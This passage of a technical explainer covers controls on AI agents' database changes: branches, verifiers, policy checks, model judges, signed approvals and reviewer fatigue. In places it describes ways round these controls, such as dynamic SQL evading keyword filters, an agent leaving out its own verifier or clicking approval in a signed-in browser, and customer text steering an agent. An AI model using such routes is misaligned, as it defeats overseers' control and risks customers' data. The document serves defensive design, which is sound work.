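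None of these limits matters much for the rental firm, which needs one branch at a time for one migration. The closest BranchBench workflow is failure reproduction, in which a single worker makes ten branches and deletes each after use. Both Neon and DoltgreSQL completed it. The limits begin to matter when an agent tries hundreds of alternatives, as some of the more capable search methods do.

### A verifier before the merge

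A branch keeps an agent's mistakes out of production only until somebody merges it. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) propose a merge condition that does not depend on trusting the agent. They adapt it from proof-carrying code, a 1990s method in which the recipient of a program sets safety conditions and the program's author supplies evidence that the program meets them. Here, the owner of the data writes a verifier, a function that examines a branch and returns true or false, and the branch can be merged only if the result is true.

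For the rental firm's deletion, the verifier could check that the branch has lost no recent bookings. If the pipeline saves a copy of the table on the branch before it runs the DELETE, one query is enough:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM bookings_before b
WHERE b.return_date >= current_date - interval '3 years'
AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM bookings a WHERE a.id = b.id);
```

The verifier returns true if the count is zero. With the original V214, the count would be 59,160. The check is less reliable if the agent writes this query itself. An agent that misread three years as three months would probably repeat the error in its own test, and the deletion would pass.

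Tagliabue and Greco, who both work for Bauplan, demonstrated the idea on one staged fault. They broke a pipeline with incompatible versions of two Python packages and let agents based on several models try to repair it. The agents could read logs, query tables, create branches and start new runs. The models differed greatly in how often they succeeded, though the paper gives no success rates. Failed repairs, such as GPT-5-mini's, did not disrupt the lakehouse. Tagliabue and Greco present this as a demonstration of feasibility, and it supports their main point that the safety of production need not depend on how good the model is. It provides no evidence about agents that try to get past the verifier, because the task gave the agents no reason to do so.

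Calling this method a "proof" overstates it. A formal proof covers every possible run of a program, whereas a verifier checks only the conditions its author thought of, on the data the branch holds. The query above would pass a migration that lost the word "no-show" from 412 bookings. Bauplan's protocol also runs the tests on the temporary branch before the merge, so if other changes have reached main in the meantime, the merged state is untested. A platform could prevent this by bringing the branch up to date with main, testing it again, and merging only if main has not changed since the update.

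A verifier is also useless if the agent can merge without it. The sample code in *GitLake* runs the test as an ordinary "if" condition in the same script as the merge, so an agent that writes such a script can leave the test out. Tagliabue and Greco mention a stronger arrangement, withholding permission to merge into main. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026), which goes further, the owner registers the verifier with the platform, the platform runs it, and an engineer confirms the merge.

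### Effects outside the database

A branch isolates rows and tables. It cannot isolate an email, a payment or any other action that takes effect somewhere else.

Suppose the rental firm's database adds a row to a table of outgoing emails whenever a booking is deleted, and a separate mail program reads that table and sends the messages. V214 adds 61,000 rows to the branch's copy of the table. No emails go out unless a mail program reads those rows. But a thorough team may test its whole application on the branch, including the mail program, and if that application has the real mail password, it will tell 61,000 customers that their bookings are gone. The branch also contains any emails that were waiting when the pipeline created it, so some customers would receive those twice. Discarding the branch doesn't recall any of these emails, and it deletes the firm's record of sending them. Refunds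 carry the same risk if the test application can reach the real payment provider.

The usual precaution is to give test passwords, or no network access, to anything that runs on a branch. Bauplan runs pipeline functions without internet access, but this does not restrict the agent that wrote them, which may have other tools. A branch also contains real customers' details and does not limit what the agent reads. Controlling where those details may go is a separate problem.

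Ang and colleagues point out in *Agentic Data Environments* that an agent's work is spread over files, running programs and caches as well as the database. If a pipeline branches only the database, a program may keep using an outdated description of the tables that it holds in memory. If it branches only the program, trial updates reach the shared database. Their prototype, Checkpoint-lite, saves the state of files and memory together. In preliminary tests it took 1.46 seconds to save 1 GB, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool. They say an outside service could offer versions of its own, or the agent could work with recorded or simulated responses.

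Sometimes the firm can postpone the outside action. The table of outgoing emails already does this if the mail program reads only production's version. Emails that the agent triggers on a branch stay in the table, where a reviewer can read them, and go out only if the change reaches production. Postponing doesn't help when the agent can't continue without a result, such as whether a customer's bank has accepted a refund.

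## Automated checks on a proposed change

The trial run of V214 deleted 61,000 rows, which revealed the mistake, but the pipeline stopped only because somebody had configured it to compare that number with 1,840. That comparison is a simple policy check. Liquibase's *Policy Checks* defines a policy check as an automated rule that evaluates a proposed schema change before it runs. The same method works for changes to rows, and the rental firm needs it more for those than for schema changes.

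### One check, step by step

A check on the DELETE in V214 goes through five steps:

1. It parses the statement, which means turning the text into a syntax tree. At the top of this tree is a DELETE. Below it are the table and the condition, which consists of two comparisons joined by AND.
2. It reads the operation and the objects from the tree: a deletion from `bookings` that uses the columns `status_code` and `return_date`.
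3. It looks up facts that the statement doesn't contain. The target is production, the table holds customers' details in 200,000 rows, and the trial run removed 61,000 of them.
4. It evaluates the rule using these facts.
5. It passes the change, blocks it, or escalates it, which means holding it until a person decides.

Some checks skip the parsing and search the text for words. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' plans against formal rules, requires any query containing "DELETE" to contain "WHERE" as well. Taken literally, that rule passes the following statement, which empties the table:

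```sql
DELETE FROM bookings;  -- no WHERE clause needed
```

It also blocks an INSERT that stores the customer remark "Please DELETE my account". A parser avoids both mistakes because it ignores comments and treats quoted text as a value. But parsing doesn't help if the rule omits a statement it should block. *Soteria* also forbids "DROP TABLE", "DROP DATABASE" and "TRUNCATE", but these terms don't cover the DROP COLUMN in V214.

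Parsing is also difficult because every database product has its own dialect of SQL. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) describes a parser that uses a language model to divide statements in any dialect into segments. If it can't divide part of a statement after several attempts, it keeps that part whole and labels it as unsegmented. A policy check should block or escalate anything it can't parse, because otherwise an agent could bypass every rule by using unusual syntax.

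A team can use a general policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent or Amazon's Cedar, for the last two steps. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that these engines evaluate each request alone, keep no state between requests, and can only allow or deny. Tallam proposes six further outcomes: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll it back. Open Policy Agent's rules can already return any structured value, including the word "escalate", so the criticism about outcomes is too strong for that engine. The lack of state matters more, because an engine that evaluates one deletion at a time can't distinguish the thirteenth small deletion from the first unless the pipeline supplies a running total among the facts in step 3.

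### Two rules applied to the faulty deletion

Liquibase lets teams write their own checks in Python. In simplified Python, two rules for the rental firm could look like this:

```python
def delete_needs_condition(statement, context):
    if statement.operation == "DELETE" and statement.condition is None:
        return "block"
    return "pass"

def large_delete(statement, context):
    if statement.operation == "DELETE":
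        rows = context.expected_rows
        if rows is None or rows > 5000:
            return "escalate"
    return "pass"
```

V214's deletion has a condition, so `delete_needs_condition` passes it. The rule would also pass `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE true`, which deletes every row. The count of 61,000 exceeds the limit of 5,000 in `large_delete`, so that rule escalates the change and a person sees the count before anything happens in production. After the agent corrects the file, the count is 1,840 and both rules pass the change.

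The limit of 5,000 rows is a guess about what is normal at this firm. A limit of 100,000 would let the faulty deletion through, and a limit of 1,000 would make the correct one wait for a person. If the rule also covered UPDATE, it would escalate V214's second statement, which is supposed to change all 200,000 rows. A tighter rule would escalate any deletion that exceeds the agent's own count of 1,840 by more than 10 per cent. It would catch a mistaken deletion of 4,000 rows, which the fixed limit lets through, though only if the agent had counted the right rows beforehand.

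The source of `expected_rows` matters as much as the limit. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command estimates how many rows a statement will touch without running it. In production, it would return an error for this deletion because `status_code` doesn't exist until V214 creates it. On a branch where the earlier statements have just run, the column exists, but PostgreSQL has no statistics for it yet. PostgreSQL then assumes the column has 200 equally common values and would estimate that the deletion affects at most about 2,000 rows, so `large_delete` would pass it. The pipeline has to refresh the statistics before using EXPLAIN or, better, run the deletion on the branch and use the real count.

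### What each source of information can decide

A check can use the text of the change alone, the text and the schema, an estimate from the database, or the results of a trial run. For V214, these checks differ as follows.

| Information used | What the check can find | What it still can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The DELETE has a condition; another statement drops a column | How many rows match |
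| Text and schema | The table and columns exist; a trigger fires when someone deletes a booking | Whether some bookings have a status word that the mapping omits |
| Planner's estimate | The rough size of the deletion, if the statistics are current | The exact count; anything a trigger does |
| Trial run on real data | 61,000 deleted rows; bookings left without a code | Waiting caused by production's users; whether the firm wants these bookings gone |

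Some useful rules need only the text of the proposed change. Squawk, an open-source checker for PostgreSQL migrations, has a rule against dropping columns, which would flag V214's third statement. Changing a column's type is harder to judge from the text alone. A statement that limits a text column to 50 characters is harmless if the old limit was 20 but may lose data if it was 200, and only the schema contains the old limit.

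A check can get some schema information by having the database plan the statement. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), a system that generates several candidate queries and tests them, first applies a light text check for problems such as unbalanced brackets, then uses EXPLAIN to find missing tables, missing columns and ambiguous names. If an agent invented a column name, its statement would fail at the EXPLAIN step within milliseconds. V214's deletion would also fail if tested against production, but for the wrong reason.

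Liquibase's *How to Validate AI-Generated SQL Before Deployment* (2026) lists problems that it says surface only in testing. They include a new index that locks a table of 400 million rows for tens of minutes or even hours, values that exceed a column's type, and rows that violate a constraint. It also lists foreign keys (rules that tie a row in one table to a row in another) that the model had no information about. Reading the schema can reveal the foreign keys without running anything, but not whether existing rows will break them. Since a text check takes milliseconds and a trial run may take minutes, it makes sense to run the text checks first and make a branch only for the changes that pass.

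### Effects that the text doesn't show

Even a perfect parser sees only the statement, and a database can do a good deal more than the statement mentions.

Dynamic SQL is SQL that a program assembles as text while it runs. This PostgreSQL block deletes every booking, although the word DELETE appears nowhere in it:

```sql
DO $$ BEGIN
    EXECUTE 'DEL' || 'ETE FROM bookings';
END $$;
```

The parser treats the body of the block as quoted text. Real migrations rarely split a word like this, but they often build a table name from a variable, which prevents the check from identifying the table the statement will change.

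A stored function is a program kept in the database. `SELECT tidy_bookings();` looks like a read, but the function it calls may delete half the rows in a table.

A trigger runs when somebody changes a row. For example, the rental firm's trigger queues an email for every deleted booking. A cascade is a foreign key set to delete dependent rows. If the agent deletes 900 dormant customers and the bookings table has such a key, PostgreSQL also deletes those customers' bookings, perhaps 30,000 of them. It still reports 900 deleted rows, because its count covers only the table named in the statement. `large_delete` would therefore allow this change even if it used the count from a trial run.

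The database's catalogue lists its triggers and cascading keys, so the check can add them to the context and escalate any deletion that would set one off. It can also escalate every DO block and every call to a function that isn't on an approved list. To catch some of what these rules miss, the pipeline can count the rows in every table on the branch before and after the trial. This would reveal the missing 30,000 bookings, whatever removed them, but not an UPDATE that leaves the number of rows unchanged.

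### Pipeline, proxy or tool

In the build pipeline, a check can cover the whole file, and there is time to use a branch. Liquibase recommends running checks on every committed change, not just before a production release, so that the author learns why a change failed while it is still easy to fix. It also advises recording exceptions with an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Exceptions without an expiry date tend to become standard practice. Pipeline checks do not affect an agent that sends SQL over a live connection.

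A proxy is a program that sits between the database and its clients and forwards their statements. A check there covers the live connection too, provided that clients have to go through the proxy. The check has to finish while the client waits, so there is usually no time for a trial run. The proxy may also receive the text of a statement with placeholders first and the values afterwards, so it has to put values such as "3 months" back into the text before checking it. The proxy can still get a row count from an open transaction, but keeping the transaction open until a person decides makes other users who need those rows wait. Rolling back and asking the agent to resubmit after approval avoids that.

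The check can also sit inside the tool that the agent calls, where it can use what the agent has read and done so far. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the agent's prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs as database tables, and tests each proposed call against rules about where its values came from. The misled agent's UPDATE of three unpaid bookings at the rental firm looks harmless in a pipeline, but a check in the tool could refuse it because the booking numbers came from a customer's remark. If a call fails, the system returns the rule it broke and some permitted sources, and the agent tries again. On four benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent, and the agents completed up to 12.7 per cent more of their tasks.

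Summers and colleagues generated policies for each benchmark task from the safety requirements that the benchmarks test. The results are therefore stronger evidence that such rules can be enforced than that a firm would think of the right ones in advance. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, raises the same doubt about its own results, because rules written with known attacks in mind will naturally block them.

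A firm that checks changes in the tool can also tell the agent the rules beforehand. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions in SQL, agents without rules submitted 166 statements that would have changed the database, across 26 tasks. When the prompt listed the forbidden operations and static checks in the tool enforced the list, they submitted none. The static checks had nothing to stop, so the drop to zero is evidence that the list in the prompt worked. Such a list works well when an agent tries to comply, and the static checks are there to stop forbidden operations when it doesn't.

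### Measured misses and false alarms

Nobody appears to have published miss and false-alarm rates for the checkers that teams run on real migrations, such as Squawk or the one in Atlas. The nearest evidence is *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, by Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who work on a database tool, LibreDB Studio. They wrote a library of 22 typical mistakes, ran them by script on several databases, and measured how many of the damaging ones each of two lists of forbidden patterns would stop. The simple list looks for keywords. The strong list removes comments and extra spaces, then looks for a wider set of destructive forms, but it doesn't parse the SQL. In the table, a case is one mistake on one database (PostgreSQL, MySQL or MariaDB).

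| Kind of mistake | Cases | Stopped by the simple list | Stopped by the strong list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or other object | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Mass deletion | 12 | 25% | 50% |
| Mass update | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Schema change | 9 | 67% | 67% |
| Right statement, wrong environment | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Statement written to evade the patterns | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Kaya and colleagues warn that they wrote the strong list and the library of mistakes in the same week. The list has a rule against an UPDATE without a condition, and the mass updates in the library have no condition, so the 100 per cent catch rate for mass updates is weak evidence of how well the list works. The failures are more informative. The schema changes that got through narrowed a column's type, which the patterns can't recognise as destructive. The wrong-environment failure, a staging cleanup run against production,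 is most like the rental firm's mistake because nothing in the statement's form is wrong. The library contains only mistakes, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports both false rejections and missed errors for queries that only read data. Its checks on the syntax tree, the schema and the query's results rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a separate set.

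Checks based on surface patterns can also raise many false warnings. *SQLCheck* (2020) looks for design faults in SQL, such as rounding errors and badly divided tables. In a comparison with an older tool on several kinds of fault, 332 of the 1,037 warnings that only SQLCheck raised for one kind were false. SQLCheck doesn't look for dangerous writes, so these figures don't apply to checks that do.

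False alarms also depend on what a check compares. Someone else may change the data after an agent plans a write but before it commits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested three guards for this situation on PostgreSQL, including 1,600 cases per guard in which the other change was harmless. The strictest guard blocked all of these cases and one based on version numbers blocked 80 per cent, while a guard that rechecked the relevant condition on the affected row blocked none. For the rental firm, this favours checking that the deletion still removes about 1,840 rows over refusing it because a booking has changed since the trial.

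### A language model as the judge

None of the fixed rules above checks the SQL against the employee's request for three years. A language model that receives both could compare "older than three years" with `interval '3 months'` and flag the mismatch, without a branch or a row count. Written policies also contain clauses that nobody has turned into code. In the tests of *NOMOS*, a model judge that applied the full policy flagged 14 writes that had passed a hand-written set of reference rules. These writes fell under clauses that the rules didn't cover, such as one requiring the agent to recalculate a price.

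Models can be unreliable judges of whether a query breaks a policy. Ang and colleagues, at Columbia University, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on trivial policies, such as a requirement that the average quantity be below 30. The models received the policy, the query and the first 100 rows of its result. They took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds and reached an F1 of only 0.4.

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of violations that the judge catches. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect judge scores 1. A judge that catches half of the violations and is right in a third of its alarms scores 0.4.

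The sample was small, at 13 queries from a standard database benchmark. According to Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, the researchers ran each query five times and varied the number of policies from 1 to 32, but repetition doesn't add new queries. The task was also an awkward one for a language model. The policies concerned averages over the rows that went into a result, and nobody can reliably work those out from the first 100 rows that came out. A database computes such an average exactly. (Enforcing policies of this kind inside the database is the idea behind data flow control.)

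The model did much better in another test in the same paper. Summers gave GPT-5.2 a description of which status changes were allowed, for example from A to B but never from C to B, and asked it to judge 1,000 UPDATE statements, 30 per cent of them invalid. It made no mistakes, though it was about 100 times slower than the equivalent rule. The two results are consistent if a model judges well when the answer depends on a short rule and a short statement, and badly when it depends on arithmetic over data it can't see. V214's "3 months" is the easier kind of problem, but the 412 bookings marked "no-show" are not, because that word appears in neither the request nor the SQL.

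The wording of a rule makes a large difference. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question and write no text, and two ordinary language models on 2,643 invented tool calls. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3 per cent of the hazards but interrupted 30.6 per cent of harmless actions. After Beno added examples and counterexamples to each rule, Jev 1.14 caught 98.2 per cent of the hazards and interrupted 4.8 per cent of harmless actions.

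The first of those interruption rates came from a false-alarm rate of only 2.5 per cent per rule, because each action was checked against 23 rules and one false alarm was enough to stop it. A firm that adds rules one by one, each of which rarely raises a false alarm in testing, can end up with so many interruptions that people learn to click through them.

Beno makes a product that uses these models, and other models wrote and labelled the test cases. Only 62 of the 1,610 hazard labels in the main test concerned destructive SQL or writes to a production database, so the totals are weak evidence about database changes in particular. When Beno cut long actions off after 16 KiB, most models missed many more hazards, and ten of them went from catching every hazard to catching 65.2 per cent, though there were only 20 such actions. This matters for migrations because V214's deletion is in its last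 line, and a judge given a shortened version of a long migration might never receive a deletion placed there.

Model judges elsewhere tend to raise false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents follow policies, a model judge marked 77 per cent of cases as violations, while people marked 20 per cent. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 violations. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026), three models looked for planted defects in descriptions of database objects. Each found at least 188 of 190, but also rejected between 12 and 22 of the 57 sound descriptions. A test that used only the length of the description did about as well overall, which suggests that the high detection rate was partly due to how the defects were planted.

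Combining fixed rules with a model judge looks better than using either alone. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared the two methods on agents' actions in general. On attacks whose harm depended mostly on intent, fixed rules were right 48.1 per cent of the time and four model judges 83.6 to 85.2 per cent. On a separate set of 630 actions, where the rules were already strong, adding a judge that intervened only when it was confident cut misses from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent and left false alarms at 2.1 per cent. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also tested a model as policy judge, attributes part of its success to giving the model prepared facts and explicit guidance instead of raw code. It adds that fixed rules give the same answer every time, but that answer can still be wrong.

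For the rental firm, this suggests giving the judge the employee's request, the SQL and the row counts from the trial, and asking whether they match. The judge should be able to escalate a change that the fixed rules passed, but never pass one that they blocked. Then, if a customer's remark reached the judge and led it to approve a change, the fixed rules' result would still stand.

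## Approval tied to one exact change

When a check escalates a deletion, someone has to decide whether it may run. That decision protects the rental firm only if that person is independent of the deletion's author and the pipeline runs exactly what they approved.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* calls the first condition segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement. Someone other than the author must approve each change, so that no individual controls the whole process. For a database, the rule also has to restrict who holds the production password. At the rental firm, the agent writes the file, a colleague approves it, and the pipeline runs it with credentials that neither of them holds. An agent that had the password could run the file without approval.

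Agents blur these roles. The employee who asked for the deletion knows best what it was for, but she also briefed the agent. If she had typed "three months" by mistake, her approval would repeat the error, so a second person should approve the change. If the agent works under her login, the system can't tell the two apart, and the agent could approve its own work. Tianzhou recommends giving the agent a separate login, called a service account, and keeping a record that attributes each change to both the agent and the person it acted for. The approval system can then refuse any approval from the agent's account.

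### From ticket to execution

Suppose the firm has moved the deletion into a file of its own, V215, which still contains the "3 months" error. A controlled change would go through these steps:

1. The employee opens a ticket asking the agent to delete cancelled bookings older than three years.
2. The agent writes V215 and states that it expects to delete 1,840 rows.
3. The pipeline runs V215 on a branch, applies the policy checks and attaches the results to the ticket.
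4. A routing rule uses the results to decide whether the change can pass automatically and, if not, who must approve it.
5. The approver reads the request, the SQL and the trial's results, and accepts or rejects the change.
6. An approval service that the agent can't write to issues a signed record of the decision.
7. The pipeline compares that record with the file and the target database, runs the file inside a transaction, checks the row count and commits.
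8. The service marks the approval as used.

The routing rule in step 4 determines how much work people have to do. In Tianzhou's examples, a migration on a development branch needs no approval, while a change to a production table of financial data goes to a database administrator. The rental firm could sort its changes by how easily it could undo them:

| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Any migration on a development branch | Nobody |
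| Add an empty column in production | Nobody, if the checks pass |
| Fill `status_code` from `status` | One colleague, who sees the trial's row counts |
| Delete bookings | The person responsible for the bookings data |
| Drop `status` | That person and the database administrator |

### What an approval has to contain

A comment on the ticket such as "fine to delete the old ones" covers whatever the file contains when the pipeline runs it. An approval for one exact change is more specific:

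```
grant:        g-0871
file:         V215__delete_old_cancellations.sql
sha256:       7c1e...b4
target:       rental-production
effect:       delete 1,800 to 1,880 rows from bookings
approved by:  m.okafor
expires:      2 October 2026, 18:00
uses:         1
```

Each field stops a different mistake.

| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the file | The agent edits the file after the approval |
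| Target database | Somebody approves a run on a test database, and the file runs in production |
| Expected effect | The approved text matches far more rows than the approver expected |
| Approver | The author approves the change |
| Expiry and number of uses | The pipeline runs the file again next month, when more bookings match |

The hash must be cryptographic, such as SHA-256, not an error-detecting code like Flyway's checksum. Even a cryptographic hash covers only the text of the file. If V215 called a stored function, somebody could rewrite the function after the approval without changing the hash. V215 does use `current_date`, so the same text selects more bookings each day.

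The expected effect matters most in the firm's case. Suppose the trial ran on a test database of forty invented bookings, and the approver relied on the agent's summary and accepted V215 with the error in it. When the pipeline runs the file, the hash matches, because she approved the faulty file. The target is also correct, and the approval has not expired. But the DELETE removes 61,000 rows. She approved about 1,840 deletions, with a limit of 1,880, so the pipeline rolls the transaction back, whatever the reason for the difference.

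A count can't show that these are the right 1,840 bookings, because a wrong condition that matched a similar number of rows would also pass. The firm could avoid this by having the trial save the identifiers of the bookings it deleted and putting a hash of that list in the approval.

### Logged confirmations and grants

Many agents ask for permission in their own chat window. An employee reads "Delete 1,840 old cancelled bookings?" and clicks yes, and the agent's software logs the click. The logged click is weak evidence of approval because the agent wrote the question, which may not describe the SQL accurately, and the agent's software wrote the record.

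Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes such a confirmation from a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues. In his example, constructed for teaching, a firm's agent emails documents, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve in advance a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. For one email, the authorisation server's log contains a grant with the right recipient and hash, and the mail gateway records the delivery of a file with the same hash four seconds after the approval. Three separately written records agree. For a second email, to a press address, somebody appears to have clicked yes in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant, so the email broke the policy.

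Zhao takes the distinction partly from a draft on agent identity by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. According to the draft, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and need to be bound to a grant from the server. The draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Its minimum list of fields for an audit record includes the action an agent requested but omits arguments such as the recipient. A database record with only those fields would show that the agent asked to delete bookings, but not which ones.

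The distinction makes sense independently of the draft, because if only the agent's side recorded an approval, the records could look the same whether or not a person had given it. A grant solves this problem only if the agent can't approve it. Zhao's model assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from its holder. That assumption fails if the agent controls a browser where the employee is already signed in, because the agent can open the approval page and press the button itself. Requiring a physical security key for each approval would make this much harder.

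Neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the approver understood.

### When the data changes after approval

An approver might accept V215 at 4 p.m., and the pipeline might run it at 2 a.m. In between, a customer disputes an old cancellation and a staff member reinstates the booking. That booking was among the 1,840 the approver agreed to remove, but it should no longer be removed.

The deletion can carry its own conditions. If the trial saved its list of bookings as a table called `approved_deletions`, and the firm fixes the cut-off date, the pipeline can run this:

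```sql
DELETE FROM bookings b
USING approved_deletions a
WHERE b.id = a.id
AND b.status_code = 3
AND b.return_date < DATE '2023-10-01';
```

The statement deletes only bookings that are on the approved list and still cancelled. It skips the reinstated booking, so the count falls to 1,839. This also works if the member of staff is changing the booking while the statement runs, because PostgreSQL makes the DELETE wait for the other change to commit, then checks the conditions again on the new version of the row.

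### How often guards block safe writes

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measured how many unsafe writes each guard lets through and how many harmless changes it blocks. The guards differed greatly on the second measure. The researchers defined sixteen operations, including deleting a stored file, granting a role and applying a schema migration, and paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and is about to promote it. In the harmful case, another writer then marks the validation as failed. In the harmless case, the other writer only updates an audit number. Both changes raise the snapshot's version from 17 to 18, but only the first makes the promotion unsafe.

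For the main test, the researchers timed the competing write to land between each guard's check and the agent's write. They ran 3,520 trials per guard on PostgreSQL. The percentages below are shares of all those trials. They don't add up to 100 because a good guard also refuses writes that really are unsafe.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
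| Check the conditions, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the database changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refuse if the row's version changed | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Put the conditions in the write itself | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the row, check the conditions, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |
| Check authorisation in another system, then write with the other conditions | 9.1% | 0% | 74.4% |

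A separate check was no better than none, because the competing change always arrived after it. Locking the row first gave the highest share of safe completions, since the other writer had to wait for the agent to finish.

The last row is closest to the rental firm's arrangement, because the firm's approval service is separate from its database. The pipeline may check with the service that the approval is valid, then delete the bookings just after the approver has withdrawn it. The test had eleven equally common conditions, so 9.1 per cent, or one in eleven, is what one would expect if the guard failed every time somebody withdrew an authorisation between the check and the change.

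When competing writes arrived at random times, as in ordinary traffic, this guard let through unsafe writes in at most 0.5 per cent of attempts, and the separate check did so in at most 0.2 per cent. Without any guard, unsafe writes got through in up to 66 per cent of attempts under heavy traffic. A check immediately before the write therefore removes most of the danger from a ten-hour wait, but it leaves a gap of milliseconds that somebody could exploit deliberately.

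The firm could close that gap by keeping its grants in a table in the production database. In a single transaction, the pipeline would lock the grant's row, confirm that the grant is still valid, and delete the bookings. A withdrawal would either arrive first and stop the deletion or wait until the deletion had committed. The agent's account must not be able to write to that table.

#### Conditions that nobody wrote down

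Conditions built into the write protect only against the problems they cover. The researchers tested five hazards that they had left out of the guard's conditions, and the guard let all five through in every trial. In one, an approval expired between the agent's read and its write, and the guard allowed the write because it checked that the approval existed but not that it was still current.

The cruder version check stopped three of the five, including the expired approval, because those changes happened to alter the row's version. It missed the other two, which involved changes in other tables. This supports using version checks on rows that seldom change, but they would block too much if applied to the whole bookings table.

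One of the two hazards in other tables was a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. At the rental firm, the equivalent is a refund claim that an employee attaches to an old booking. Adding a subquery to check for references stopped the deletion if the reference had already been committed, but not if the two transactions overlapped. The researchers fixed this by making both writers lock the file's row first, which raised the median deletion time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds.

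#### Where the guard gets its information

The version check worked only if the pipeline had recorded the version itself. When the guard used the version number in the agent's proposal, it let through unsafe writes in 4.9 per cent of decisions. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong version number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the row's version after the harmful change, so the write passed. For the same reason, approvals should use the hash that the pipeline calculated and the row count from its own trial.

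The wording of a refusal strongly affected whether agents tried again. In 1,839 cases where no retry was safe, agents retried 48.2 per cent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and could read only a possibly outdated copy of the data. When they could read the current data, they retried 26.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 5.2 per cent when the message added that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6 per cent when it identified the precondition. The rental firm's pipeline should therefore return "the approval covers 1,880 deletions and this run made 61,000" instead of "approval invalid".

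The researchers ran small models on their own machines, and larger ones may react differently. They also chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so a version check at a real firm could block a different share of writes than 36.4 per cent. The ranking of the guards should hold more widely, because it follows from what each one checks and when.

### How well people review changes

An approval can be correctly signed and bound to one file even if the approver didn't read that file. In the largest published test of this, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

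The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were asked, partway through a coding session, to approve a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal permission prompt. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". It is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it.

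Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an administrator would be with a production database, but the result is still hard to dismiss. According to the published counts, the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

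Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Anthropic lists deleting rows from a production database as an example of serious harm. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions, and the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

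People seem to pay more attention when they review a larger piece of work. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users caught something dangerous. But a migration file with its trial results is more like a plan than like one more prompt in a long series, so reviewers may give it similar attention.

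#### Approval by outside boards

Companies doubted the value of formal approval long before AI agents. In *Implementing technology change*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90 per cent of them, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes. This doesn't show that the boards were useless, because major changes are more complex and the people proposing a change may correct it before a board meets. The FCA concluded that many boards may be coordinating changes more than checking them.

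DORA found in its 2019 research that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it made changes less likely to fail. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a post by the deployment software vendor Octopus Deploy, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used surveys from 2014 to 2017 and found no correlation between outside approval and the rate of failed changes.

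These findings are correlations, and they could hide a real benefit of approval. DORA says that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding more approvals, so heavy approval may be most common where changes already failed most often. DORA attributes the findings to slow approval, which leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches that fail more often. The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better.

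DORA prefers that a colleague review the change while it is still in development, supported by automated tests, and accepts this as a way to separate duties. For V215, that favours a reviewer who works with the bookings data over a weekly committee.

### Saving the reviewer's attention

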